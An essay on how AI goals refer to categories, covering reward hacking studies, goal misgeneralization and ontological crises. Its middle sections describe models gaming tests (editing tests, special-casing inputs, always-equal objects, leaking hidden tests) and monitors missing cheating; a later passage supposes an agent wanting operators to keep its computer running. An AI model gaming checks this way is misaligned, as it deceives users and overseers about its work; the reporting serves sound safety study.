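CLIP's training helps explain the mistake. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, so responding to writing would have helped CLIP match pictures with captions. If a neuron's meaning depends on what training selected it to do, the spider neuron may be working correctly when it responds to the word "spider". But "iPod" was still the wrong answer, because Goh and colleagues were asking about the object in the picture.

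Later models also group different kinds of representation together. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a feature, or recurring pattern of activity, in a Claude model that was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. In October 2025, they described features shared by prose, code that draws images, and pictures made of keyboard characters. One was active for eyes in all three. By strengthening such features while a model was drawing, they could turn a frown into a smile.

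So at least some modern networks have an internal category that includes both drawn smiles and verbal descriptions of smiles, as Yudkowsky suspected. That category is useful for a system that has to discuss both. Its existence doesn't show that the network treats a drawing as a human face, because other features can represent the difference. It also doesn't show that the network would try to produce either one.

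### Whether a fake watch is still a watch

Language models can also be asked directly what belongs to a category. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) compared models' answers with a collection of human ratings for questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?", on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The questions covered 798 adjective-noun combinations. Six of the twelve adjectives were privative, such as "fake" and "counterfeit", the kind that Partee discusses.

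People don't always take adjectives like "fake" and "counterfeit" to mean that something falls outside the category. They never count a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but they usually count a fake watch as a watch. A fake crowd may be a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but is less likely to be one if it is made up of painted dummies. The answer depends on which features the adjective takes away and whether something needs those features to belong to the category.

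When a short story settled the answer, the best language models did about as well as people. They did equally well on combinations that never occurred in a very large sample of web text, so they probably weren't repeating answers they had read.

Without a story, people often disagree, so Ross and colleagues compared the full distribution of human answers with the probabilities each model gave to the possible ratings. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the best model, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.25 or less on about 75% of the combinations. It did badly when an ordinary adjective had an unusual effect. For example, people's answers about whether a homemade cat is a cat were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", but nearly every model favored "definitely yes".

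The models may have given their ratings without first working out what a homemade cat could be. When Ross and colleagues had Llama write twelve stories about one before rating it, the stories included knitted and cardboard cats, and Llama's ratings came closer to people's. But this method was less successful overall, meeting the same standard on only 61% of combinations. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

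A follow-up paper, *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025), tested whether analogies could explain the answers. For example, someone might reason that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch. The researchers wrote a program that predicted people's ratings from the most similar familiar combinations. On new combinations, its answers differed from people's by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.17 for Llama. Llama and the program also tended to succeed and fail on different combinations. The researchers conclude that people and language models probably work out at least some answers by combining the meanings of the words.

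A language model could therefore give a humanlike answer about simulated paperclips even if it had never read about them. But where people disagree, a model that matches them perfectly would reproduce their disagreement. To use its answer as a counting rule, designers would have to specify a context, such as a stationery shop or a virtual office, or decide how to turn differing opinions into a number.

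Anyone building a machine to maximize the number of cats according to Llama would also have to decide how to describe each object to the model. If they called every candidate a "homemade cat", the machine would have good reason to make cats out of cardboard. If they mentioned the cardboard, Llama would probably not count them as cats. Llama's agreement with people on three-quarters of a list of phrases is encouraging, but a maximizer could exploit a single exception if the object was easy to make.

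### Agents that run past the coin

The evidence so far concerns how systems classify things, which may differ from what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

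This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended one only in training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favor one goal over the other. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on what counts as an instance. They trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem. That was the wrong choice if their goal was to reach lines, but their goal could equally have been to reach yellow things.

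Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than a thousand agents in a simplified version of this maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they conclude that the agents detected the target through one of the image's three color channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Even agents trained identically except for the random numbers used could end up with different preferences. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that examples don't determine a category, and suggests that a system's inductive bias may not determine it either.

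These agents were small networks trained without text, and nothing suggests that they had a concept of a coin or a line separate from whatever guided their movements. So we can't say that they knew what their trainers wanted and ignored it. Language models are different because we can ask them what their users meant.

### Passing tests without working code

Programmers test code by comparing its output with the right answer, and developers reward language models in training for code that passes such tests. A program that passes its tests is a proxy for a program that works, just as a photograph of a paperclip is a proxy for a paperclip. Usually a program that passes also works, but a model can sometimes write one that passes without working.

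METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. For example, some models altered the function that timed their programs so that slow programs appeared fast. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 afterwards whether its solution had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. These answers show that o3 could identify the violation when asked, but they don't prove that it had considered the user's intentions while it was working.

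It can be hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One altered test requires a function that recognizes prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes must violate the instructions.

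GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on a set of tasks from real software projects, each with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles with the same kind of alteration. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others added a special rule for the exact input in the test. The most ingenious method was to return an object programmed to count as equal to any answer the test expected.

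The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on puzzles whose tests contradicted one another. The loosest version told the models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was obeying half of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When the instructions told them to stop and report any flawed tests, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

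This suggests that better instructions can change what a model pursues without teaching it anything new about prime numbers. Strict instructions helped less on the larger software tasks with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under looser ones. Letting it stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9%, so part of the cheating seems to have come from requiring the models to keep submitting answers to tasks they couldn't honestly complete. Claude Opus 4.1 used this option much less.

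The tasks in *BAITBENCH* by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) are fairer in this respect, since an agent can always finish them honestly. In each one, an agent analyzes a table of data and tries to get the best score on a public test. In one task, every row belongs to some user or device, e, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is the row's 50 measurements, β contains the weights for combining them, and bₑ is a fixed amount that depends only on e. An agent can learn β honestly. It can also look up the same user's earlier values and average them, which reveals bₑ and improves the public score. A hidden test contains only new users, so the lookup is useless there.

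Prasad and colleagues tested seven recent agents on three kinds of task and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. One could argue that the agents that weren't warned did what they were asked, because they had only been told to get a good public score, and averaging a customer's past values is sensible if the same customers will come back.

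An AI judge reviewed the runs that counted as cheating and looked for signs that the agents had recognized the shortcut or questioned their method. It found such signs in at least 88% of these runs for six of the seven agents. An agent can recognize a shortcut without recognizing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, usually presented its shortcut as a successful strategy.

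### Measuring a model that cheats

What counts as an instance can also affect how people measure an AI. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. To compute it, METR has to decide what counts as completing a task.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task doesn't allow. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests contained. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats the runs with cheating.

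| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both describe the same model doing the same tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have finished the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it.

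### Knowing what people mean and pursuing it

The agents that ran past the coin may never have learned the category their trainers intended. The language models that cheated often had enough information to recognize the intended category but pursued the score anyway. That could mean they had a different goal, but a system can also fail to act on information it has without having a different goal.

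Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this by having gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained separate programs, called probes, to read the model's situation from its internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes correctly identified whether it had the key in every case they hadn't been trained on. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it.

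They measure the mismatch between what the model appears to believe and what it does as

R = maxₐ′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)].

Here a is the action the model chose, a′ ranges over all four possible moves, and g is the value, inferred from the model's choices, of the square a move leads to. E is the average over the situations the model might be in, according to the probes. If R is zero, the model took the best action given its apparent beliefs and values. The average R fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards.

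These numbers are rough, because the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Still, it is implausible that the model collided with walls because it wanted to. A single action that conflicts with what a model knows is therefore weak evidence of a different goal. Reward hacking is stronger evidence because it consistently raises the score, whereas careless mistakes would presumably lower the score about as often as they raised it.

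Okcu and colleagues also found that a network may contain information that has little influence on what the network does. Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision changed its next move, but editing the internal activity that their probes had read gave them only limited control. Similarly, if engineers found an accurate representation of steel paperclips inside a machine, they would still need to check whether the machine's actions depended on that representation.

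Writers on AI disagree about how much a language model's grasp of human concepts helps with the original problem. In his 2023 LessWrong essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people value. He took this as evidence against earlier claims, especially by Yudkowsky and his colleagues, that specifying human values for a machine would be extremely difficult. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was making it care. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

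Yudkowsky's old dispute with Hibbard gives some support to both accounts of what he believed. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of building a friendly AI as "one of communication", namely conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". If that was the problem, a model that already draws those boundaries roughly where people do has solved a substantial part of it. But in 2006, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that nobody gives the AI its code to check against the programmers' wishes, because the AI is the code. That argument is about what an AI pursues, so even a perfect understanding of human categories would not answer it.

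Whatever Yudkowsky meant, Barnett is right that designers no longer have to describe every bend in a wire, because they can refer to a category the model has already learned. A language model told to "order some paperclips" will probably order steel or plastic ones, since its knowledge of the word helps determine what it does. The strict instructions that reduced GPT-5's cheating on puzzles to 1% worked only because the model could recognize a flawed test.

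Training may reward something other than the category the model understands. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that optimizing the observed reward reliably raised it but did not improve a hidden measure of safe performance, and sometimes lowered it. The paper attributes this to optimizing imperfect objectives with capable models, and says that standard improvements to training will probably not be enough to fix it. In the factory that rewards whatever its sensor registers as a clip, a language model might use its excellent understanding of paperclips mostly to predict what the sensor would accept.

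A second model could instead use its own understanding to check the first. Zhong and colleagues found that language models acting as monitors detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on programming puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on larger software tasks. Such a monitor makes ordinary cheating riskier. But if the factory then used the monitor's verdict as a reward, training would favor whatever cheating the monitor missed, and its understanding of most other cases would not prevent this.

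## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can start with the goal its designers intended and lose it later, even if nobody touches the goal's code. A utility function is defined over things in a world model, and the kinds of things and states that make up that model are its ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the new one may contain nothing that the old goal refers to, a problem called an ontological crisis.

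*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) compares an agent whose model of the world changes to a devout Christian who bases her goals on the Bible and then loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to find a new basis for that goal in what she now believes. A program may have no way to do this. If it counts objects of the type "paperclip" and its new model has no such type, it returns zero or stops with an error, however many paperclips there are.

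### Diamonds made of indivisible atoms

The standard example is a machine that makes as much diamond as it can. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond because its definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, seems precise. Suppose programmers who know only the physics of about 1900 build such a machine and give it unlimited computing power. Its world model represents each atom as a basic object, with a number for its type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

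AIXI's designers couldn't find the diamonds in an arbitrary program. These programmers avoid that problem by allowing only hypotheses that describe the world as a large collection of atoms in this format and include a rule for how light produces the webcam's signal. The machine can therefore count the diamonds in any future it considers.

Then the machine sees experiments showing that atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is really an atom with six protons, and keep caring about diamonds. The machine can't do this because none of its hypotheses include protons. It has to find a universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same webcam signal. According to Arbital, the simplest one contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam.

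The machine now believes that the diamonds in front of its webcam are part of a simulation. Its utility function counts only type-6 objects, which on this hypothesis exist only in the universe outside the simulation. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe, and it isn't obvious what behavior this would lead to. Its programmers wanted real diamonds, but the machine doesn't count them, much as a maximizer of steel clips doesn't count simulated clips.

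A machine that believed in quantum physics but placed no value on anything in a quantum universe would behave in the same way. Let Q be the set of hypotheses in which atoms have parts, and suppose that every outcome under those hypotheses has the same utility, c. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = c × P(Q) + Σ P(h) × U(a, h), summed over the hypotheses h outside Q.

The term c × P(Q) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. Even if the machine were 99.9999% sure that atoms have parts, it would choose its actions based entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that they don't. This is why Arbital describes the machine as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

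In a comment on Arbital, a reader objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. The reader argues that specifying a world model by hand and then labeling the parts that are diamond seems unlikely to work anyway. A system that learned from its perceptions what "diamond" refers to could use the same method again after adopting new physics, and its beliefs about the word would probably change along with its beliefs about atoms.

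This is a good objection to the example of the machine with the type-6 objects. A language model, for example, learned the word "carbon" from people who already believed in protons. But a system that relearns what a word refers to still has to decide whether the word covers cases that its old model of the world couldn't describe.

### Whether carbon-14 is carbon

Suppose the diamond maximizer reacts as the chemist does and redefines carbon in terms of nuclei. All carbon nuclei have six protons. Most also have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old model had one kind of carbon atom, so the old goal contained no rule about neutrons. The maximizer could replace "type 6" with "an atom with six protons", which includes carbon-14, or with "an atom with six protons and six neutrons", which excludes it.

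Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a great deal. We are used to valuing whole human minds. Once we describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, we find animals that have some of the parts, such as empathy and planning, but not others, such as complex language. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much the chimpanzee matters. Anyone who rewrites "person" as a list of parts has implicitly made that decision, perhaps without thinking about chimpanzees.

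Redefining a category by its parts settles new cases, but whether this takes a value judgment depends on the category. A jeweler who wants hard, clear stones can decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count by finding out how they behave, because she already knows what she wants diamonds for. The dispute over chimpanzees does take a value judgment, because it is about what matters. The diamond maximizer can't decide the way the jeweler does because it has no further purpose for diamonds.

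A diamond maximizer might act very differently depending on whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal. Carbon-14 is very rare in nature, but it forms when neutrons strike nitrogen. If it counted, a maximizer that had used up the ordinary carbon within reach might start converting nitrogen. But half of any carbon-14 decays back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so an agent that valued diamonds by how long they lasted would have less reason to do so.

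*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose an AI could learn to translate its world model into human concepts from a limited set of objective questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. If a correct translation also depended on our values, which nobody put in the data, where would the AI have learned them? One answer in the discussion is that they came from the assumption that the concept has a true boundary. We could instead accept that the boundary doesn't settle some cases, and let the AI decline to answer those. That would be reasonable for a system that reports facts, but a maximizer has to assign a value to every outcome before it can choose.

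### A map from the new model to the old one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc proposed a way for an agent to translate its goal into the new model.

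In his method, each state y of the old model has a utility U(y). For each state x of the new model, a map φ gives a probability distribution over the old states that might correspond to it. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

U′(x) = Σ φ(y | x) × U(y), summed over the old states y.

This is the composite U(φ(x)). The map runs from the new model to the old one because U accepts only old states.

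Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the models work, not on what their states are called. If two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to a one-to-one match.

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability and then produces an observation. Let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of observation probabilities. In addition to φ, which maps new states to old ones, De Blanc introduces a map from old states to new ones, written ψ here. He looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. To simulate the new model, for example, one translates a new state into old ones with φ,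 predicts the effect of the action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ.

He measures the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation R, it is

D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / R(i)).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is large when R gives a low probability to something that is likely under P. Adding up the divergences for every starting state, de Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimize

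Σ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sum is over all actions a, and each product applies its maps and tables from right to left. The last two terms compare the models' observations.

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

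The table shows the best map his program found. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, in which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Corresponding old place | New utility if only the right end has value | New utility if value rises along the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the left end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | About 1.5 |
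| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, the right end | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1, so the agent should go there. This matches de Blanc's intuition, though he says one could, with some strain, imagine the agent is one step from the end because the corridor is longer than it expected. The agent's eyesight helps rule that out. At the fifth place, the agent always sees the right end. If φ matched that place to one of the old middle places, the old model would give this observation a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite.

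The models still can't simulate each other perfectly. If the agent is at the third place in the new model and moves right, it reaches the fourth. In the old model, it starts at the second or third place with about equal probability and moves to the third or fourth. Translating that result back into the new model gives the correct place, the fourth, a probability of only about 36%, with 14% for the third and 50% for the fifth. The error arises because the old corridor has four places and the new one has five. It doesn't affect an agent that wants to reach the right end, but it could affect one with a goal about the middle.

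### Limits and criticisms of the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite models and would take too much computation for large ones. His program found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes. The map in the table is the best of ten runs. Since φ determines the new utility function, an agent that settled on another solution could end up with a different goal. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when one model takes longer time steps than the other, and when states vary continuously.

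One critic imagines an agent that wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions and then discovers there are a hundred. If φ groups the new positions in tens, the last ten all have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to go beyond the first of them. Another commenter replies that φ gives probabilities, so the new utility can rise gradually, as it does in the middle of the corridor. The critic would prefer a smooth or simple utility function whose average over each group of new states equals the old value.

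Smoothness makes sense for positions on a line, but it is risky for categories. A smooth function might give a nearly finished paperclip most of a paperclip's value. If the last bend took most of the energy, a maximizer would then make wires without that bend.

The same critic suggests that the agent usually won't have to search for a map, because the evidence for a new model also shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. This seems right about many scientific discoveries, but knowing how a carbon-14 nucleus differs from other carbon nuclei doesn't tell the agent whether to count it toward its goal.

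A more serious weakness is that φ matches states by what the agent can predict, not by what the designers wanted. Suppose the old model has a state called "paperclip on the tray", and the new model distinguishes a steel clip from a plastic copy. If the two look the same to the agent's camera and move the same way when its arm pushes them, φ matches both to the old state and gives both that state's full value. The agent's mistake about plastic copies then becomes part of its goal, though the designers might have expected a better model to correct it. Calling the old state "paperclip" doesn't prevent this, because de Blanc requires φ to ignore names.

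For the same reason, φ would probably classify carbon-14 as carbon, because the old model correctly predicts how it bonds and is wrong only about its weight and slow decay. That may be what the programmers wanted. But if an agent's old model contained people and no chimpanzees, φ would classify chimpanzees by how well a model of people predicts them, and that isn't an obvious reason to care about them more or less.

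### A paperclip maximizer that learns its world is a simulation

Suppose a paperclip maximizer inhabits a detailed simulation without knowing it. It values steel clips but not simulated ones. It then finds convincing evidence that its whole world is a program running on a computer in an outer world. Everything it called steel, including all its clips, was always data.

The agent might keep valuing the clips in its own world. It might also start to value the clips it simulates on its own computers, since these are data too. Or it might value only clips in the outer world, because only those contain steel. The table compares these goals.

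| Event | Values clips in its own world | Also values simulations it runs | Values only clips in the outer world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent bends a wire in its own world into a clip | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent runs a simulated clip on one of its own computers | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Somebody makes a steel clip in the outer world | 0 | 0 | +1 |

There is a good case for still counting the original clips as paperclips. If Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real digital objects, the agent has learned what its clips are made of, not that they don't exist. Putnam's argument about water also supports this, since the agent's word "paperclip" may have referred to digital clips all along. Steel clips in the outer world would then be like XYZ, the liquid in Putnam's thought experiment that resembles water but isn't water.

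The argument for the other goals is that the agent's original goal had two rules, to count the clips in its world and not to count simulated clips, which conflict after the discovery that its world is simulated. If the agent drops the second rule, it can keep counting its own clips, but it seems to have no principled reason to exclude those simulated on its computers, which would give it an easy way to raise its score. If it keeps the second rule, its own clips no longer count, and only clips in the outer world do. The diamond maximizer also ends up valuing only the outer world, although its belief in a simulator is false.

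De Blanc's method favors the original clips. A state of the agent's new model is a pair (s, w), where s is the state of the simulated world and w is the state of the outer world. As long as the computer runs normally, the old model predicts s as well as it ever did, and the agent's observations depend only on s. The natural map is therefore

φ(s, w) = s, which gives U′(s, w) = U(s).

The old model can't predict w, so some error remains. But a map that used the old states to track w instead of s would predict the agent's observations badly. The clips on the agent's own computers are part of s, and they still get the zero that the old utility function gave them. Clips in the outer world are part of w, so they don't affect the agent's utility.

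An agent can translate its goal using a map between its old and new models of the world if the goal assigns utilities to states. If the designers instead gave the agent a sentence such as "make steel paperclips, not simulated ones", it has to interpret the sentence before it has any utilities to translate. The map doesn't determine which half of the sentence the agent should give up if it can't keep both.

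Assigning a utility to every old state still leaves some questions open. If the operators run a second, identical copy of the simulation, the map gives the same utility as before, although an agent that counts individual clips might reasonably conclude that there are now twice as many. If the operators pause the program for a year, the old goal doesn't specify whether clip-seconds continue to accumulate. De Blanc lists different time steps among the problems he hasn't solved.

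The state where somebody has switched off the computer is even harder to map, because nothing in the old model corresponds to it. De Blanc's map φ still has to assign it probabilities over the old states that add up to one. Suppose the old states are having zero, one or two clips, with utilities of zero, one and two, and φ divides "switched off" evenly among them. "Switched off" would then have a utility of one, and an agent that expected to have no clips would prefer it. Giving "switched off" a utility of zero seems more sensible, but somebody would have to add that rule.

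An agent that values only the clips in its own world might still have reason to care about the outer world, since the operators could delete all its clips. If it could influence the operators, it would want them to keep the computer running.

### Learning that ghosts don't exist

The alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses a similar crisis in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. He develops Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to make the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three possible reactions:

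- You keep your values as intact as possible and drop only the explanation, so you still think lying is wrong.
- You give up every value that you explained by ghosts and keep what is left, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- You keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by asking which you would have come to hold anyway.

If your beliefs and values already determine how you would react, an AI trying to help you can work out your reaction and act on it. The difficult case is when you have a reaction but would want to think carefully before trusting it. Demski concludes that you would then need philosophical help.

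The simulated agent is better off in one respect, because its clips still exist, though they aren't what it thought. Pärnpuu distinguishes a change in a model's level of detail from a "warrantless goal", whose object turns out not to exist, such as the goal of finding your sister when you don't have one. Learning that steel is data is a change in the level of detail, unless the goal required steel that wasn't data. In that case, the agent's world never contained a paperclip, and its goal was warrantless.

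The agent is in a worse position if its goal really was warrantless. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still enjoys dancing and can ask which of her other values she would have held without that belief. A paperclip maximizer has no other values. It could keep making the objects it used to call paperclips, just as she could keep telling the truth. But she probably always had other reasons to tell the truth, while the maximizer never had another reason to make paperclips.

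### Better abstractions

Arbital points out that a realistic agent would switch between descriptions of the world instead of always representing it atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about fundamental physics, and its goal might then fail to pick them out.

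Suppose a paperclip maximizer models each clip in its warehouse as an object with a length and three bends, and its rule counts those objects. To save memory, it starts to model a full box as a single object labeled "100 clips". The rule finds no bends in that object and returns zero. If the agent tips the clips onto the floor, it models them individually again, and the count rises to 100. An agent that kept this rule would therefore have a reason to empty every box. A programmer could easily correct the rule, but an agent that keeps improving its model could create such problems faster than people could find them.

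Demski's example of depression shows that an improved model can also lack the category. We talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can't keep track of all these connections, and an AI's more detailed model has no variable called "depression". The AI shouldn't just convince people that depression is gone, and it would do poorly if it relied on their simpler model.

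Demski doubts that people's goal can always be translated well into the AI's model, though translation is the obvious approach. If there is no good translation, he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He suggests that the AI should use models that people themselves believe track what they care about. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to recognize depression better than you can, even if you couldn't follow her theory. Similarly, a stationer could trust a metallurgist's judgment about which clips will keep their spring, but the metallurgist is no better placed than the stationer to say whether a simulated clip is a paperclip.

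### Recent formal work

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents also applies when one theory replaces another. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory fully explains how those parts are related, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables. This helps de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from any fairly large region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from a distant one. A quantum model that explains what those regions have in common must therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

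Natural latents don't always exist, and most of the interesting ones are only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the effect of approximation with a coin. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails is more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, so we can usually learn the majority result from either batch. The majority result isn't a natural latent, because the batches are independent only once we know the coin's bias. But anyone who knows the bias can still predict the majority result with an average uncertainty of no more than about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for a completely unpredictable result.

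But most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. So the translation can be very accurate on average but unreliable in borderline cases. This is a problem for a maximizer, which may produce large numbers of borderline cases if they take few resources to make.

Other recent work avoids having to translate a fixed goal from one model to another. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent revises its beliefs about what causes what, but its model keeps a special variable for utility through every revision. The paper suggests it is reasonable to assume that the agent observes this variable directly. De Blanc had considered a similar solution, in which the goal refers only to the agent's perceptions, but found it unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. A goal about the reading on a paperclip meter would still apply after any change of theory, but it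 would be open to the same tricks as a goal about camera images.

*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. The agent infers what kinds of objects there are, how they behave and what earns a reward, and it keeps a list of candidate goals along with a program that predicts rewards. If it revises its model of the objects, it can also revise its hypothesis about the goal, because the game provides evidence about what earns a reward. A paperclip maximizer that revised its goal in this way would need a similar source of evidence about whether simulated clips count.

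People's feedback could be such a source. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's ontology as a list of features, such as how many paperclips there are, and suppose that she values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. An AI may use different features. If f is the list of the AI's features and a table M converts them into hers, then her features are Mf. With R as the list of her weights, the value of an outcome is

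G = R · (Mf) = (MᵀR) · f,

where Mᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. The AI can therefore represent her values in its own terms, with MᵀR as the weights.

Suppose her only feature is the number of paperclips, with a weight of 1, while the AI separately counts steel, plastic and simulated clips. The table then has a single row, (1, 1, m), where m is 1 if simulated clips count and 0 if they don't. Lang and Forré prove that a person's feedback fully determines her values if we know how she forms her beliefs and those beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If she has never been asked to judge an outcome with simulated clips, her feedback fits m = 0 and m = 1 equally well.

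## Writing objectives for categories with disputed cases

A person's feedback may fit two goals equally well, one that counts simulated paperclips and one that ignores them. The designer can then settle the question herself or build an agent that behaves acceptably without an answer. Suppose a stationery firm tells its machine to make paperclips, and the machine works out that it could simulate them on the office computer. The table shows what it would do under five ways of writing the goal.

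| Approach | What the designer supplies | What the agent does with a simulated clip | Where the approach fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define paperclips and add exceptions | A definition and a list of exclusions | Counts it, unless the definition or an exclusion rules it out | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Stay close to known examples | A few paperclips and a preference for narrow rules | Doesn't make it, if every example is a physical clip | Odd things inside the narrow rule, and good things outside it |
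| Keep rival interpretations and ask | Labeled examples, unlabeled objects and a person to answer questions | Asks about it, if the interpretations disagree | Disputes that never show up in the objects it has seen |
| Treat the stated goal as evidence | A goal and a description of the setting she wrote it for | Ignores it as a way to raise the score, if the agent plans for the worst case | Missed opportunities, and goals the agent never considered |
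| Refer to the purpose | The reason for wanting paperclips | Rejects it for a stationer, makes it for a company that builds virtual offices | Purposes that conflict or don't exist |

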